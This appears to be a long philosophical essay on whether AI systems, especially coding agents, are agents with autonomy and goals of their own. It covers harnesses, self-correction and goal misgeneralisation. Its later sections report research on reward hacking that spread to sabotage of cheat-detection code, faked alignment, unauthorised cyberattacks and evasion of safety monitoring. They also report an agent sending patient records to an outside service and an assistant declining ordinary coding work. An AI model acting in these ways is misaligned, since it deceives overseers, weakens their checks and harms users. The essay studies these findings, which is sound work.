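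*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without another's help. A system has none if a person must act on its output, a little if it acts while a person supervises, and a lot if it acts successfully on the physical world on its own. *Planning* begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases the further ahead the system can plan. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks involves beliefs and the ability to reflect on them. He thinks a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever its other abilities.

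Dung assesses plain language models, ChatGPT and game-playing programs. The table extends his definitions to AlphaZero and a coding agent like the one in the example.

| Dimension | Base model | Chatbot without tools | AlphaZero | 2026 coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: accurate prediction is the only aim that helps explain its outputs in general | Minimal: it tends towards replies that people rate highly | High, within a game: it combines the rules with separate estimates of how good positions are | Moderate: it keeps working towards a result after setbacks, but how it weighs outcomes is unclear |
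| Autonomy | None: it waits for a prompt | None: it waits for each message | Moderate: it learned to play without human examples, but cannot adopt a new goal | Moderate: one request starts many steps, but the goal comes from the user |
| Efficacy | None: it only produces text | None: a person has to act on its text | Low: its moves affect only a game | Moderate: it changes real files and runs programs, often under supervision |
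| Planning | Little or none: it prepares for some later words, but did not learn from the effects of its outputs | Minimal: its reward covers a reply, not a long project | High, within a game: it searches several moves ahead | Moderate to high: its reward depended on finishing tasks with many steps |
| Intentionality | No good evidence | Unclear: it can state reasons, but they may not explain its output | None: it cannot consider whether a reason is a good one | Unclear: it revises stated plans when tests fail, but the same doubt applies |

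A coding agent plans better than a base model mostly because of reward training. Its greater autonomy and efficacy come mostly from the harness, without which the same model would only produce text in response to messages. Millière and Buckner, summing up Dung's account, conclude that systems based on language models are "more like passive tools than self-initiating actors". That description fits a chatbot better than a coding agent that works for hours on one request.

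AlphaZero scores at least as high as the coding agent on three dimensions, but it can't do anything outside a board game. The total score would therefore be a poor estimate of how much harm a system could do.

### Does the agency come from the harness?

A sceptic could accept the whole table and still say the coding agent's agency comes from the software around it. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) calls a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers have designed. It reserves "agentive" for a system whose goals, identity, decisions, self-regulation and learning come from within, and it counts only agentive systems as genuine agents. Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, highlights the paper's requirement that learning be continuous, with the system updating its own weights from experience after release.

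The distinction is a good way to measure independence. Somebody else sets the coding agent's goal, and its weights are the same after the task as before. But the distinction seems too strict as a condition for agency, because a man with severe memory loss who keeps his plans in a notebook is still an agent when he follows them. Some of the coding agent's competence also comes from the model itself. The model undid its first repair when the quarterly report went wrong, although nothing in the harness specified that step, and a much weaker model in the same harness would probably have got stuck. Training on whole tasks moves this kind of competence into the weights. The researcher who posted the paper wrote that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves", and such training is a step towards them.

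An agent has to remain identifiably the same thing over time, and Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that a language model is a poor foundation for this. The model stores nothing between calls. It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce contradictory answers, and a small change of wording can greatly change its behaviour. It receives everything about the world, including its goal and its supposed identity, as text. A memory helps, but only by adding more text to the prompt. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) gives the example of a software agent that takes on another identity halfway through a task, which could disrupt its planning and work.

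People and companies change too, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a person persists regardless of how anyone describes them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while a language-model agent depends on its description. They are right about the source of the stability, but it is less clear why stability that comes from text should count for less if it lasts long enough to finish the job. A harness can repeat the goal in every prompt, and in training, an attempt that wanders off the task usually gets no reward. Perrier and Bennett also call the size of the problem largely an empirical question, and want developers to measure how stable these systems are. They conclude that such systems are not *normal* agents. That is no reason to think the systems are harmless, since a few words on a web page might redirect an unstable agent with access to a bank account.

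In his account of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Newport raises the simplest objection, that a fairly ordinary computer program was running the loop. This is true, but running the loop is different from choosing the actions. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose a relevant test, which *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* also explains. A marionette has no mind of its own, however lifelike it looks, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain what it does. Nobody controls the coding agent in this way. Its programmers had no beliefs about the quarterly report, and reading the harness's code would not help anyone predict which file the agent would edit.

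Newport is more convincing about responsibility, since companies choose to connect these loops to powerful tools and leave them running unsupervised. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that models are agents, because this can shift blame from the developer to an opaque network. But accepting that a system is an agent doesn't excuse the company, just as a dangerous dog's choice of whom to bite doesn't excuse the owner who let it off its lead.

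Chai and Railton offer a way to accept much of what the sceptics say without denying agency. On their profile of seven capacities, goals set by others and fixed weights lower the coding agent's scores for autonomy and learning, and an unstable identity lowers its score for planning and self-monitoring. They also consider language models' reasoning about hypotheticals still fairly shallow. Even so, the agent shows some of these capacities. In the example, it represented the state of the project, pursued a result over seven calls, and changed course when a test contradicted its expectation. Chai and Railton allow a robot vacuum cleaner a modest amount of agency, so it would be odd to deny any to this system. This is a low standard, though, and meeting it doesn't make a system anything like Harari's mercenaries.

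### Which part is the agent?

Calling "the AI" an agent leaves open whether the agent is the weights, one running copy of the network, the character in the text, or the whole system.

The weights are a file of numbers that can serve thousands of users at once, repairing invoices for one and drafting a wedding speech for another, so they don't have the goal of repairing invoices in the way that a single task does. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly doesn't count a language model on its own as an agent, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next. Butlin could reply that reward training changed the weights, and that they carry the history that makes later outputs count as actions.

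A running copy of the network handles one call at a time. The harness could have sent each of the seven calls to a different computer, or the last three to another company's model, and the repair could still have continued from the same record. So a single copy is probably not what carried out the repair.

The character is the helpful programmer whose words the model writes. A base model can switch characters whenever the text changes. Post-training makes the assistant the usual character, so there is more reason to treat it as lasting. But the character cannot edit a file without a harness to carry out its requests.

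The whole assembly of model, harness, tools and record has the goal from the first call to the last, keeps track of what it has tried and changes the files. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly identifies the agent with the organised loop that the components make possible. For tasks like the repair, the assembly seems the best choice of agent, though its boundaries are not always clear. Perrier and Bennett note that two agents can share one model and parts of one memory, and that a single agent can switch between memories. When one loop starts ten others, a person could count one agent or eleven. Chai and Railton allow both counts, since an organised group can be an agent while its members are agents too.

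The part that needs changing depends on what has gone wrong. Shutting down the harness ends the repair, and nothing in the weights will resume it. But if reward training had taught the model to make failing tests pass by deleting them, shutting down one assembly would leave this tendency in every other assembly that used the same weights. The developers would have to retrain the model, or guard against the behaviour in every harness that runs it.

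## Does correcting itself through interaction make a system autonomous?

A thermostat corrects itself through interaction, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous, since a person chose the temperature it maintains. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting of, say, 20 degrees, and switches the heater on when the room is too cold. This lets it make up for the draught from an open window without any information about windows. The coding agent that repaired the invoices page also corrected itself when it undid its first attempt after a test failed, without being told to. People often take this kind of self-correction as a sign of autonomy, and it is part of what Harari means when he says that AI can "learn and change by itself".

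### Feedback and purpose

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines have purposes, and they tied purpose to feedback. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their essay grew out of a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between how things are and a goal.

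Rosenblueth and colleagues classify a thing's behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, regardless of what the thing is made of. In their sense, a clock has no purpose of its own because its hands do not move toward a final position, and a gun has none because someone can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose. They hold that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reduce the error. The torpedo keeps adjusting its course as the ship moves, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim on the way.

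Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose a controller changes the temperature at each step by *k* times the error. Then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

If a room starts 4 degrees too cold and *k* is 0.5, the error falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. If *k* is 2.5, the room becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 too cold, then 13.5 too hot. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare these growing swings to those of a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

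They also point out that a person who reaches for a glass chooses the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. With the torpedo, the crew chooses the purpose. Feedback explains how the torpedo follows the ship, but not why anyone wanted to sink it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* likewise says that feedback regulates behaviour once a target is active, but does not settle which target should become active.

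### Four things a system can correct

A system can correct an output to bring it closer to a fixed target. It can revise its plan for reaching the target. It can change its weights, or whatever else stores what it has learned, and so behave differently from then on. Or it can revise the target itself. A medical student does all four if she crosses out a wrong answer, changes her study timetable, gets better at chemistry, and decides she doesn't want to be a doctor.

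| System | Corrects its output | Revises its plan | Changes what it has learned | Revises its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, by switching the heater on and off | No | No | No, a person turns the dial |
| Q-learning program | Yes, once its estimates change | No, it stores a value for each action and no sequence of steps | Yes, after every step | No, the developer wrote the reward |
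| 2026 coding agent | Yes, it edits code until the tests pass | Yes, when a step fails | Only in stored notes; its weights stay fixed during the task | Only sub-goals; the user sets the task |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least sometimes |

A system can have one of these abilities without having another. The Q-learning program constantly updates what it has learned but has no plan that it could revise, while the coding agent constantly revises its plans even though its weights stay fixed. So saying that a system "corrects itself" isn't very informative unless we also say what it corrects.

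Changing a target isn't enough for autonomy of goals. Many thermostats lower their target from 20 degrees to 16 at eleven at night because somebody programmed them to. A person who revises a goal usually does so because of other things she cares about. A student may give up medicine because it would leave her no time for music. She didn't have to invent her values, but she needed more than one to make that choice. A program with a single reward has no other value to weigh it against.

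Designers have good reason not to let a machine revise its target freely. Russell and Norvig warn in their textbook that an agent that judged its own success could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself that its performance was perfect. People do something similar when they decide they never wanted the prize they failed to win. A Q-learning program that could rewrite its reward might give itself 10 points for standing still.

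### Autonomy as learning

Russell and Norvig define autonomy by where a system's knowledge comes from. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts and learning, according to *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on their chapter. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns which corners collect dirt has more autonomy than one whose programmer listed them, and it will still work after the owner moves the sofa. Engineers seldom want complete autonomy from the start, because a machine with no built-in knowledge could only act at random.

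The Q-learning program does well by this standard. Its estimates started at 0, and it learned the rest from its own steps. The coding agent is harder to judge. Nobody wrote out its knowledge by hand, but most of that knowledge comes from text about other people's experience, and its developers fixed the weights before it worked on the invoices page. During the task, it found out for itself that a quarterly report used the same filter. How autonomous it is depends on whether its training counts as its own experience.

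In either case, the definition covers only knowledge. Suppose one Q-learning program earns reward for cleaning a floor and another for dirtying it. If both start with no knowledge and learn equally well, Russell and Norvig would have to call them equally autonomous, although neither chose its task.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. By their definitions, an interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, an autonomous system can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes. Autonomy in this sense is easy to achieve, since a kitchen timer changes its state every second with nobody touching it. Adaptability is more demanding and is the most interesting part of their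 account.

They add that a system has these properties only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features someone has chosen to describe. An observer who records only the moves of the Q-learning program from the two-state example will see its rule change from "take" to "walk". A programmer who counts the table of estimates as part of the program's state will find a single update formula that never changes. Both descriptions are correct, but the program is adaptable only in the observer's.

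Floridi and Sanders wanted a notion of moral agency that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. On their account, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. Among their critics, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf asked in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008) whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. They imagined a table that controls the agent's behaviour. If the agent can't modify the table, they argue, the designer bears full responsibility. Even if the agent can modify all of it, the designer keeps a large share, because somebody decided to build and release a machine that could do that. A company therefore can't escape blame by making its product more adaptable.

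### Norms of its own

Other researchers start from biology. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms.

They apply these conditions to several cases. A gas in a container fails because only the container holds it together. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor isn't an action because it follows no norm of the person's. When a cat warms her kitten, the norm belongs to the kitten, whose temperature has to stay within limits, but it is the mother who acts. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will die if it doesn't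 feed.

For Barandiaran and colleagues, a norm is something a system can fail to meet. The laws of nature aren't norms for a planet, because it can't fail to follow them. But a bacterium can fail to find sugar, and the failure matters to the bacterium itself. Failure doesn't matter to a thermostat in this way. If the heater breaks, the people in the room get cold, but nothing happens to the thermostat.

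They regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. They require a network of processes that acts to keep itself going, in which each process would run down without the others. Habits or social practices might form such a network, and in principle a machine might too.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. A model is kept going by people and hardware rather than by its own activity, and its norms come from a measure of error that somebody else chose. It partly meets the condition of being a source of activity because its outputs become its later inputs, and it meets this condition more fully when a harness gives it tools and memory. They call such a system an automaton, which can carry out operations without human intervention but can't define its own identity and norms.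 In the terms used here, it has operational autonomy without autonomy of goals.

Two of their supporting claims need qualifying for newer systems. They write that using a model leaves no trace in it, which is true of the weights, but many products now store notes that affect later sessions. They also write that models never "realize" a mistake unless prompted, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length often correct a step without the user asking, and coding agents do so whenever a test fails. Their main argument still holds, since the agent is working to a standard that the user and developer supplied.

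In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms manufacture themselves and therefore have a goal that nobody gave them, staying alive. In his view, an algorithm may select among tasks without direct human intervention, but its goals always come from outside, and he thinks no language model will ever set its own. He also held that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, but coding agents now do this routinely when they fix a bug from a vague complaint.

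Organisms and machines can't differ only in whether their goals come from outside, since people also get many of their goals from their upbringing. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a person can internalise social norms and act on them. The norms are her own because she loses something when she fails to meet them.

It is also unclear why staying alive should matter so much. A program that earned money online, paid for its own servers, and stopped running when the money ran out would be closer to the bacterium than any chatbot is, and it might meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. A guided torpedo can sink a ship even though it meets hardly any of them.

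*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) may help to explain why self-correction looks so much like a mind at work. Macrine proposes that throughout human evolution, only living, vulnerable beings communicated fluently and responded to what others did. Language models now produce the same signals without needing to keep themselves alive. She predicts that people will keep responding to these signals even when they firmly believe the system has no mind. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the common experience of being polite to a chatbot that apologises for its mistake.

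### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Perhaps these writers disagree because no system is autonomous or non-autonomous in itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice somebody has to make first.

An observer has to draw a boundary, for example around a person alone or around the person and the stick in her hand, and choose which variables to include when working out whether an action started inside it. Goals are especially hard to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. A goal expressed as a reward of 0 for every outcome fits any behaviour, since no choice could have earned more. Some extra principle has to rule such explanations out, and Abel and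 colleagues mention simplicity and usefulness as candidates.

Whether the coding agent adapts also depends on what counts as adaptation. A failed test leads it to edit a different file, which is adaptation if any change in output counts. But its weights stay the same, so it doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule from inputs to outputs counts.

Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued against making agency depend on an observer. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw a boundary around the first, and a third around the second, without end. They conclude that some things must draw their own boundaries, as a cell does with its membrane. This is a good reply for systems with a membrane, but a coding agent has nothing like one, so its boundary remains open to dispute.

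Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames are clearly better than others for a given question. If the question is whether an agent can delete a database, for example, the boundary should include both the model and its tools.

### How well do language models correct themselves?

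A language model that reviews its own answer often has no independent check comparable to a thermostat's thermometer, because the same weights that produced a mistake also have to detect it.

Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models can correct their own reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 per cent to 75.1 after one review and 74.7 after two. GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 91.5 and then 89.0. The models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. When the researchers used the known solutions to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on known solutions in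 this way.

Training can improve a model's ability to correct itself. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model makes two attempts at each problem and gets a bonus during training for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Without the bonus, a model can get just as much reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of a set of competition maths problems at the first attempt and 41.4 per cent at the second. Afterwards, it solved 60.0 per cent at the first and 64.4 per cent at the second, with nobody telling it which answers were wrong.

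Both experiments are now dated, but they show that developers can train models to correct themselves. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports this. Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, he found an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent, meaning that the models often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models already had the ability but needed a cue to use it. Tsui suggests that ordinary training examples seldom show a writer making a mistake and fixing it, while training by reward does expose a model to its own mistakes.

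Outside feedback still helps a great deal, and a coding agent can get it easily. Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. If each of 50 steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time and nothing repairs a failure, the whole task succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the agent catches and repairs half its failures, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Practice in the real world can help too, as it did for the robot planner that had to move a cup before opening a drawer.

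These gains make systems better at working without supervision, so they increase operational autonomy. In every case somebody else decided what counted as correct.

### Do models now learn while people use them?

Some experimental models do change their own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, describes a model that reads a passage and writes its own study notes, which software then uses to train it. The researchers rewarded notes that led to better answers. The model's accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without access to them, rose from 32.7 to 47.0 per cent, slightly better than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

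Companies still generally keep the weights of deployed chatbots and coding agents fixed during use, but some have shortened the time between use and retraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that it retrains the model behind its typing suggestions on users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

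Cursor's illustration of its reward shows who sets the target in such a system. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

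which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. The weights adapt to millions of users, but the 25 per cent doesn't move until somebody at the company changes it.

Learning from use can even make a system less independent. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and the company withdrew it within a day. Tay changed through interaction faster than most current chatbots do, and this let whoever talked to it control how it behaved.

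### Can a model question the plan?

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) that language models lack something more basic than learning. When a plan fails, they write, a person can treat the failure as a technical obstacle to a sensible plan or ask whether the plan made sense. In their view, only someone who can ask that question takes responsibility for a plan and makes it their own.

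They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a course of action started by the earlier text and can't find the plot itself absurd. Giving a model tools, a body or the ability to learn from outcomes doesn't change this by itself, because the model can take in any amount of new information and still treat every surprise as a problem to solve within the plot. They admit that people often carry on thoughtlessly too, although people can stop.

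The invoice repair fits their description. The agent dropped its first solution but never asked whether the company needed an invoices page, though a human programmer wouldn't normally ask that either.

Models do sometimes ask about their instructions. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) by removing details from descriptions of software faults. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, which supports Archer and Suhendra. When they did ask the user questions, their results improved by up to 74 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. About 35 per cent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches,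 and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. Most of these questions concern how to do the task, so they are weak evidence against the claim.

Refusals are better evidence. In March 2025, Ars Technica reported that Cursor's assistant had written about 800 lines of a racing game for a user and then declined to continue. It advised the user to write the rest to understand the program and be able to maintain it. The assistant was objecting to the plan, not to a technical detail. Models also refuse requests they could easily carry out, such as helping to harass somebody, and often give reasons.

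Archer and Suhendra could answer that a refusal is one more plot. People on programmers' forums often tell beginners to do their own homework, and a model trained on those forums may do the same. That could well be what happened with the racing game. But if every objection counts as extending a plot, no behaviour could show that a model had questioned one, and evidence can't test the claim. A fairer test would be whether a model that is hours into a task reliably notices when events have made the task pointless and proposes stopping, including in situations unlike its training. Occasional refusals don't meet that standard, but "cannot" is still a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

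Even a reliable refusal wouldn't establish autonomy of goals. When a model declines to help with harassment, it follows a standard that its developers trained into it and that outranks the user's request. An accountant who refuses to falsify a company's books also follows a code she learned from others, but she can come to think the code is wrong and live by a different one afterwards. A model can write a good essay criticizing its developers' rules, but writing it doesn't change the model's weights.

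Archer and Suhendra treat the ability to step back from a plan as a mark of responsible intelligence, and they think a truly general intelligence would use it to avoid carrying out an absurd command. It could also use that ability to question why it works for somebody else, as Vortigern's mercenaries did when they noticed how weak their employers were.

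## Do trained systems acquire goals their designers did not choose?

The designers of a reinforcement learning system specify a reward that shapes its weights, rather than writing a goal into it directly. If training gave a system a different goal from the one its designers intended, it could work against them even if its goal never changed afterwards. Vortigern's mercenaries, by contrast, turned on him after they came to see their position differently.

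### Why a reward is not automatically a goal

A policy network doesn't usually receive its reward as an input. Developers use the reward to adjust the network during training, much as a breeder makes greyhounds faster by breeding only the fastest, without the dogs knowing what he is selecting for. After training, developers can delete the code that calculates the reward without changing how the system behaves.

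Several aims can also earn the same reward. Suppose a robot gets a point each time it puts a ball in a box, and the box is always in the corner of the room. A robot that aims to put balls in boxes, one that aims to put them in the corner, and one that aims to earn points would all make the same movements and get the same score, so nobody could tell them apart while the box stayed there. Which aim the network learns therefore depends on other things, such as which is easiest to learn.

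Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that researchers have often wrongly assumed that a system trained on reward will want reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If its decisions are aimed at collecting rubbish, it has no reason to press the button.

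Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. He also thinks that proofs about reinforcement learning have misled people. Some proofs guarantee that a system will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it explores thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

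Other researchers replied in the discussion below the essay that a system that understands its situation well should earn more by aiming at whatever will be rewarded than by aiming at the task, because rewards seldom match the task perfectly. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 rooms the robot can't reach the bin, but the person will press the button if the rubbish is out of sight behind a sofa. A robot that aims only to put rubbish in the bin gets 950 rewards, while one that aims to get the button pressed gets 1,000, so training will tend to favour the second.

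That doesn't quite show that the robot wants reward, because a robot that only wanted floors to look tidy would also get 1,000. The case for reward-seeking is stronger when training covers many unrelated tasks, because aiming at reward works for all of them, while aiming for tidy floors doesn't help with writing code or proving theorems. Turner allowed for this possibility in the essay. He also limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, and said that he had not yet analysed language models. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before their reward training starts, and he has since said that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022.

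Whether a system pursues reward also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. He is clearly right about some, such as R-Max, which explicitly searches for the actions with the highest total reward. Turner is right that reward doesn't become a goal by definition, but only experiments can settle whether a particular system pursues it.

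### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on this question used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on 100,000 different levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

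The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal its designers intended does not.

A program that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so the success rate needs a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained program on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that just ran and jumped to the right. The researchers think the trained program's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained program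 kept jumping against the wall at the end while the coin lay visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the program was much more likely to go for the coin if the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. By a rough calculation, this adds only a small incentive to seek the coin. If running right collects a randomly placed coin 55 per cent of the time, a program that ignores the coin misses it in 0.9 per cent of all levels (45 per cent of 2 per cent). Its average score, leaving aside other failures, would be 9.91 instead of 10. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

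Designers can easily vary the coin's position once they know that position is the problem. But in a complicated task, many things correlate with success, and designers may not know which of them the system has learned to pursue.

It is also hard to say exactly what the CoinRun program had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the program went straight through all 114 times it got there. But its critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor, the part that chooses moves, had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, so neither had learned the goal the designers intended.

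The CoinRun experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is correct, but not that the program had a goal in a demanding sense. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour, without any representation of the end of the level or search for ways to reach it. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't shown that the network contains such a search process. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits a fixed rule. They calculated this comparison for artificial paths on a simple grid, where it worked well, but they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

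In another of their games, the program used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, even though half the keys were useless. In effect, collecting keys had become a goal in itself, although keys had been valuable only for opening chests.

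### When language models learn to cheat

Language models can also earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may pass a programming test by making the program exit before the test can fail. Such cheating doesn't show that the model wants reward, just as copying an answer doesn't show whether a student wants a high mark or only wants to go home.

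Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes how a model's other behaviour changed when it learned to cheat. The researchers gave the model information about ways of cheating, then trained it by reward on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also started cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' values, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

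Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it continued to misbehave in tasks that involved tools. Explicitly allowing cheating in the training instructions worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct largely disappeared. Whether cheating led to other misconduct therefore seems to have depended on what it implied about the character the model was playing. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat against the rules are more likely to do other bad things than people who follow unusual rules.

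*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a later experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. It seemed to be seeking reward within each episode, and it behaved well in tests where nothing was clearly grading it. The model is closer to Turner's reward optimizer than anything in CoinRun, because it used several means to get reward. However, the researchers had selected environments that would encourage cheating.

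Severe misbehaviour can also develop without anyone trying to produce it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its checks before release had not shown signs of misalignment this severe. It adds that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Good behaviour learned in one situation can also carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving when they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. When the researchers instead trained models on cases very similar to the test, the models scored better on the test but behaved no better in separate audits. They had apparently learned how to behave in that kind of test, much as the CoinRun program had learned where coins usually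 were.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the November 2025 study, however, cheating on programming tasks affected behaviour in quite different situations. This difference makes it harder to predict which effects of training will carry over to new situations.

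Models can also do harmful things that nobody asked for in ordinary situations. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language-model agents in scenarios with no malicious instructions. In one example, an assistant that summarises patient records in a crowded hospital decides to send them to an outside service to save time. The researchers found such behaviour across the models. Another language model judged most of the results, and people checked some of its judgements. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the agents' internal values, but the hospital assistant may have pursued its assigned task too single-mindedly. The amount of misbehaviour also depended strongly on what role the prompt gave the agent and whether it presented the situation as real, which makes a fixed hidden aim less likely.

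### Measuring goal-directedness

To find out whether a system pursues a goal, it isn't enough to see whether it succeeds. A weak chess player may be trying very hard to win, and a strong one may not be trying at all. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

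A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

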